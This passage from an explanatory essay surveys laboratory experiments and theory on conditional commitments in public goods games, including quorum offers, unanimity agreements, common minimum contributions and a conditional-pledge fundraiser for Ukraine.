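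Better responses alone predict almost nothing here. Given what the others offer, a player's threshold only determines whether that player contributes, so many thresholds lead to the same result. Suppose all five players contribute with a threshold of 5. A player who lowers the threshold to 1 loses nothing immediately, so the change counts as a better response. But if everyone does this, any one of them can then stop contributing and get 34. Reischmann shows that a group whose members follow only this rule can move through every possible combination of offers.

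He therefore also requires offers to be unexploitable, so that no change in the others' offers could leave a player contributing and worse off than now. The table shows the lowest threshold that meets this requirement in the experiment's game.

| Current number of contributors | Lowest threshold for a contributor | Lowest threshold for an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
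| 4 | 4 | None, so the outsider refuses |
| 5 | 5 | – |

An outsider to a group of three currently gets 28. They would get only 24 by contributing in a group of four but 30 in a group of five, so they can safely offer a threshold of 5. Nothing happens until both outsiders make this offer, and then all five players contribute.

Outsiders can make such offers from any inefficient outcome without reducing their payoff, so eventually enough of them will do so at the same time. With four contributors, by contrast, the outsider gets 34 and would lose by joining. Reischmann and Oechssler prove that every stable outcome is therefore Pareto efficient.

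A group may pass through efficient outcomes before it settles. If all five players contribute with a threshold of 3, one can stop contributing and get 34, and a second can then stop and get 28 instead of 24. These two may later contribute again with thresholds of 5. Neither then gains by stopping, because the other would stop too and their payoffs would fall from 30 to 28. The theorem does not give the number of periods this takes, which matters in an experiment with only 20.

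### What groups of five did

Both sets of groups contributed similar amounts at first. In the ordinary game, contributions then declined, as they usually do in such experiments. With quorum offers they rose, and over the last ten periods they averaged 93%, compared with 60% in the ordinary game. These rates correspond to average payoffs of 28.6 and 22 points per period. Reischmann had only eight groups with quorum offers and seven without, but a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

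Players with quorum offers reached an efficient outcome 92% of the time over all 20 periods, and every time in the last four. The offers helped mainly after players had seen one another's thresholds and adjusted their own, so they may help less in games that people play only once.

In a second version of the experiment, each player had a 20% chance of getting nothing from the project, and only that player knew. About two-thirds of groups of five would contain at least one such player, so groups that insisted on unanimity would usually fail. With quorum offers, the players who benefited contributed 81% of the time in the last ten periods, compared with 53% in the ordinary game. Groups that included someone who didn't benefit started lower but caught up by about the tenth period.

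About three-quarters of outcomes in this version were efficient, and contributions fell sharply at the end. Reischmann gives two reasons. Some players tried to free-ride in groups where every contributor was pivotal, which ended contributions and hurt the free-riders too. Other groups had reached an efficient outcome but still had slack, so one player could gain by leaving. When several tried this at once, the group fell below its thresholds, much as in the game of chicken described earlier.

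Reischmann counted a group as settled if at least four of its last five outcomes were identical. Of the 20 groups with quorum offers across the two versions, 14 settled, all on an efficient outcome. In the ordinary game, 8 of 19 groups settled, four of them on an efficient outcome.

The theory described individual choices less well. More than 90% of offers were better responses, but this is a weak test because most offers qualify. When all five players contribute with a threshold of 5, a player who picked one of the six offers at random would make a better response 83% of the time. Only 41% of offers in the first version and 53% in the second were both better responses and unexploitable. Under the same conditions, a random choice would meet both requirements 17% of the time, so players did better than chance but still often left themselves open to free-riding.

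The groups could do well anyway because not everyone has to be strict. With a marginal return of 0.6, defecting lowers a player's payoff if even one other player stops contributing in response. Two strict players, each with a threshold of 5, are enough to deter everyone in a group of five, even if the other three contribute unconditionally. If one of the strict players defects, the other stops contributing too, and the defector gets 28 instead of 30. If one of the other three defects, both strict players stop and the defector gets 22. An average of 41% unexploitable offers corresponds to about two players per group, although the number probably varies widely between groups.

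In the same two settings, Reischmann and Oechssler also found that all the stable outcomes they observed fit the theory and that quorum offers led to significantly higher contributions than the ordinary game. The two papers may describe the same sessions, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Unanimity is harder to reach in larger groups. If each player independently failed to make a suitable offer 5% of the time, a unanimity condition would be met in 77% of groups of five but only 46% of groups of fifteen. Casari and colleagues found in 2025 that conditional offers of this kind work in groups as large as fifteen, according to Oechssler's *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (2026).

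### Why players need two offers when amounts vary

A single threshold works well when players contribute everything or nothing. A player with a threshold of 3 also contributes in a group of five, so the same offer protects the current group and allows a larger one. A single threshold no longer does both when an offer names a particular amount.

Suppose each player in the two-player game with a marginal return of 0.75 has offered to contribute 0.5 if the other does. Both get 1.25, but they would get 1.5 if both contributed a full unit. If one player changes the offer to "I contribute 1 if you contribute 1" while the other still offers only 0.5, neither condition is met, so both contribute nothing and get 1. Neither player wants to change their offer first, so they stay at 0.5.

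A second offer solves this problem. Each player can keep "0.5 for 0.5" and add "1 for 1". The added offer has no effect until the other player makes it too. Both can then move to full contribution without having risked the earlier agreement. A conditional commitment function in Heitzig's mechanism can achieve the same result, since it can contain several steps.

In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022) let each player submit two offers of the form "I am willing to contribute x units if y units are contributed in total". They extended the theorem to this setting and tested it in the laboratory. When players knew one another's benefits, almost 80% of outcomes were Pareto optimal.

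This is lower than the 92% in Reischmann's experiment, but the two figures measure different things. His players had to invest all of their points or none, and an outcome was efficient if at least four of the five invested. If they could have invested any amount, efficiency would have required at least four to invest every point. A group whose members all gave 95% would then count as inefficient, despite being very close to the highest possible payoff. The share of efficient outcomes can therefore understate how well people do when they can choose how much to give.

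### A more general theorem and the assumption behind it

Oechssler has since extended the result to a much wider class of games in a paper that he calls very preliminary. The game must have a status quo equilibrium and an outcome that everyone who cares about the others' actions prefers to it. A higher contribution by one player must also never hurt the others. Contributions can be lists of actions, so a country could offer to cut emissions, pay into a climate fund and ban deforestation if the others did enough in total.

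In each period, players submit two offers, and a central device randomly picks one of the outcomes that fit at least one offer from every player. If no outcome fits, everyone returns to the status quo. After choosing an outcome, the device replaces each player's two offers with a single offer that matches it. In the two-player example, after the device chooses full contribution, it changes both players' offers to "1 for 1" and shows the players only these revised offers.

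The revision is meant to keep the device from returning to half contributions in the next period, which could happen if the old offers of "0.5 for 0.5" remained in force. After the revision, a player who demands less from themselves risks returning everyone to the status quo. Oechssler proves that once all players have improved on the status quo, each later step leaves everyone at least as well off. An inefficient outcome can't last, because players can always add an offer that leads to a better one.

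The proof relies on players treating the revised offers as a prediction of what the others will submit next. Oechssler calls this assumption new and crucial, and argues that it is reasonable because players see no other offers and the revision never makes them contribute more than they had already agreed to. But players can still submit something different, and a player who expects the others to change their offers might not follow the assumed pattern. Reischmann's experiment doesn't test the assumption, since his subjects saw everyone's actual offers from all previous periods.

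Oechssler's definition of an unexploitable offer also excludes the risk that other players might withdraw and send the whole group back to the status quo. Under his definition, an offer is exploitable only if it could leave the player worse off in an outcome that fits everyone's offers. He acknowledges that the process may be slow in some games, and suggests that when contributions are single amounts, the device should pick the outcome with the largest total.

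### One agreement that everyone has to sign

Gürdal and colleagues tested the agreement discussed earlier, which takes effect only if everyone signs. In their experiment, 96 students played in groups of four for ten periods. Each player received 20 points per period, and the marginal return was 0.4. Players decided whether to sign and how much to contribute if the agreement failed. The agreement required everyone to contribute all 20 points in half of the groups and 10 points in the other half.

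About 80% of players signed in the first period, both when the agreement required full contributions and when it was weaker. If players decide independently, all four will sign only 41% of the time at that rate, so more players must consent for unanimity to be reliable. Consent rose under the full-contribution agreement, and 10 of the 12 groups reached it in more than half of the periods. Only 5 of the 12 groups with the weaker agreement did. From the third period on, players in the full-contribution version contributed at least 75% of their points on average, counting the groups that had failed to agree. In the weaker version, the average was always below 50%.

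Gürdal and colleagues attribute the difference to their result that signing the full agreement is a strong equilibrium. Signing the weaker agreement is not, since all four players could refuse it together, contribute everything and get 32 points each instead of 26. Some players seem to have tried to bring this about. During the first seven periods, those who refused the weaker agreement contributed more than the 10 points it required, perhaps to show the group could do better, but their contributions later declined.

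The two agreements also differ in how much a player loses by refusing. If the others contribute nothing when the agreement fails, a player who refuses loses 12 points under the full agreement and 6 under the weaker one. In practice, groups that failed to agree still contributed something. Their average payoffs were 21.8 points under the full agreement and 23.7 under the weaker one, which correspond to average contributions of about 3 and 6 points. If three players contribute 6 points each, a fourth who refuses the weaker agreement and contributes nothing gets 27.2, more than the 26 from signing. The same calculation for the full agreement gives 23.6, well below the 32 from signing. These figures are only a rough guide, because groups without an agreement may have contained unusually generous players, but they suggest that a player could sometimes earn more by refusing the weaker agreement.

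Players gradually learned to make a credible threat by signing the agreement and contributing nothing if it failed. This is the safest choice and corresponds to a unanimity program. Only about 15 to 20% of players chose it in the first period, but more than half did by the tenth. The experiment had no groups without an agreement, so it compares two agreements but doesn't measure how much either one adds to the ordinary game.

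Older experiments had less success with unanimity. As Reischmann recounts, Smith tested an auction for public goods around 1980 in which nobody contributed unless everyone accepted the result. The auction produced more of the good when players agreed, but it did not do significantly better than simpler methods once Smith included the cases where players did not agree. Banks and colleagues later tested voluntary contributions and the auction, each with and without a unanimity rule, and found that the rule seemed to lower contributions overall. The full agreement in Gürdal's experiment may have been easier to accept because it never changed and treated identical players equally.

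### Agreeing on a common minimum

Schmidt and Ockenfels tested a rule close to minimum matching. Groups of four first decided who would join a negotiation. Each player who joined proposed a minimum contribution for all participants, and the lowest proposal became binding. As with the cap in a minimum-matching program, nobody had to contribute more than their own proposal. Players differed in how much money they started with, how much they benefited from the public good and how much of it they wanted.

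The experiment compared this rule with two others. In one, each player committed only to their own contribution. In the other, players had to agree unanimously on a list of individual contributions. Players had three minutes to exchange proposals, and they played five rounds, each with new partners. In some sessions the computer enforced the commitments, while in others players could ignore them without penalty. The table shows average contributions as a share of the amount that would have been best for the group.

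| What players negotiated | Share who joined, with enforcement | Contributions with enforcement | Contributions without enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's own commitment | 83% | 45% | 34% |
| A separate amount for each participant | 88% | 48% | 34% |
| A common minimum | 82% | 83% | 52% |

The common minimum did best because it guaranteed agreement and participants still made ambitious commitments. When participants agreed on separate amounts, they committed to 87% of the best level, but they agreed only 43% of the time. With a common minimum, the lowest proposal was always adopted, and participants committed to an average of 89%, or 96% in groups where all four joined. This fits the earlier result that under minimum matching, players have no reason to set their cap below the level they would like everyone to contribute.

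The advantage of a common minimum depends on the players being different. In a further experiment with identical players, contributions were almost the same under a common minimum (57%) and separate amounts (58%). Equal contributions were an obvious solution for identical players, so those who negotiated separate amounts could find it too. The results therefore support a common minimum mainly as a way to avoid haggling over who should contribute more.

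Unlike minimum-matching programs, the experiment also let a player stay out and contribute nothing while the participants still kept to their agreement. With four identical players and a marginal return of 0.4, a player who stayed out would get 2.2 times the endowment if the other three contributed everything, compared with 1.6 times for joining. If a second player then left, the remaining two would do better to agree to contribute nothing. Staying out is therefore tempting as long as three others join, just as defecting is when more players cooperate than a quorum requires.

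Most players joined anyway. They joined at nearly the same rate when they negotiated only their own commitments, so being pivotal probably had little to do with it. Schmidt and Ockenfels point to evidence that many people are willing to cooperate if others do. They warn that a treaty based on the lowest proposal could fail if even one of nearly 200 countries wanted no climate policy. *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* notes that some countries may prefer to stay out of an agreement on a uniform carbon price. Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest starting with a climate club of the largest countries and using trade penalties and financial support to bring in the rest.

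Enforcement raised contributions by 31 percentage points under the common minimum, but by only 11 points under individual commitments and 14 under separate amounts. Without enforcement, a purely selfish player would contribute nothing under any of the three rules, so some players must have kept promises that cost them money.

### How people respond when they can choose any schedule

The experiments described so far limit players to a few kinds of offer. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr gave players more freedom in a 2001 experiment. As Gürdal and colleagues describe it, each subject chose an unconditional contribution and a schedule of how much they would contribute for different contributions by the others. A substantial share of subjects were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more.

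Such a schedule resembles a conditional commitment function, but players choose the two for different reasons. In these experiments, a player's schedule responds to contributions that the others have already fixed, so it can't persuade anyone to give more. A player who cares only about money would therefore contribute nothing, no matter what the others did. In a game with quorum offers, even such a player has a reason to promise a contribution, because the promise can make others contribute.

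It is also unclear whether people's natural schedules would work well if a computer ran them against one another. Suppose most people match the average contribution of the others, but three in ten always give nothing. Only 24% of randomly chosen groups of four would contain no free-riders. In the remaining groups, the matchers would follow the free-riders down to zero, as average-matching programs do. Even a group without free-riders would end at zero if the matchers all gave slightly less than the average.

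A slower version of this process may explain why contributions decline in ordinary repeated games. Reischmann argues that many people start out willing to cooperate if others do, then contribute less as they learn what others give. A quorum offer interrupts the decline because a small shortfall either leaves the player's contribution unchanged or reduces it to zero, which gives players a clear reason not to fall below the threshold.

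Conditional cooperators can also respond to one another during a single round. *Cycles of Conditional Cooperation in a Real-Time Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* studies a game in which players add to the fund bit by bit and can react as others' contributions arrive. Everyone starts from zero, so if every player waits for at least one other to contribute first, nobody contributes. Quorum programs have the same problem when they count up from no contributors.

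### A fundraiser in which the amount is also the threshold

Conditional offers have also raised money outside the laboratory. Oechssler and Georg Weizsäcker organised a fundraiser for Ukraine, "Your contribution squared", which brought in more than 60,000 euros. People promised to donate X euros if at least X people promised to donate at least X euros. The name presumably refers to the total raised, since 50 people giving 50 euros each raise 50², or 2,500 euros.

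The rule saves donors from choosing an amount and a threshold separately, but the donors who promise the most also need the most other people to promise at least as much. Suppose 30 people promise 20 euros and another 15 promise 40. The 45 people who promised at least 20 euros are enough to meet the first condition, but the 15 who promised 40 are too few to meet the second. If the organisers apply the rule literally, the first 30 donors give a total of 600 euros and the other 15 give nothing. If those 15 had promised only 20 euros each, the total would have been 900 euros. Letting donors submit a second, smaller promise would solve this problem.

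Fundraisers more often set a single target themselves. According to Reischmann, Rose and colleagues did this in an experiment with a green energy programme and achieved higher contribution rates than earlier studies of voluntary contributions. "Your contribution squared" avoids the risk of setting a single target too high, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people gave more than they would have given to an ordinary appeal.

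### What the computer did for the players

In the laboratory, a computer collected the players' offers, calculated the outcome and made them pay. This removes several problems that people writing real programs would face. In Reischmann's experiment, for example, nobody had to prove what another player would do or stop a chain of simulations. The computer always chose the largest consistent outcome, so players did not have to worry that everyone would wait for everyone else. They also did not have to plan for accidents, because no offer crashed or got lost.

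Players probably need to trust the computer more to enforce an outcome than to find it. Once the offers are public, anyone can check which players should contribute, but the players still need a way to collect the money. Without enforcement, contributions under the common minimum in Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment fell from 83% to 52%. A quorum could break down even more easily, because one broken promise can push a group below everyone's threshold. Neither Reischmann nor Gürdal and colleagues tested what happens when players can break their promises.

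The subjects also could not write their own code. Reischmann's experiment allowed only offers that never contribute less when others contribute more, which rules out pivotal-only programs and the conflicts they cause over who contributes.
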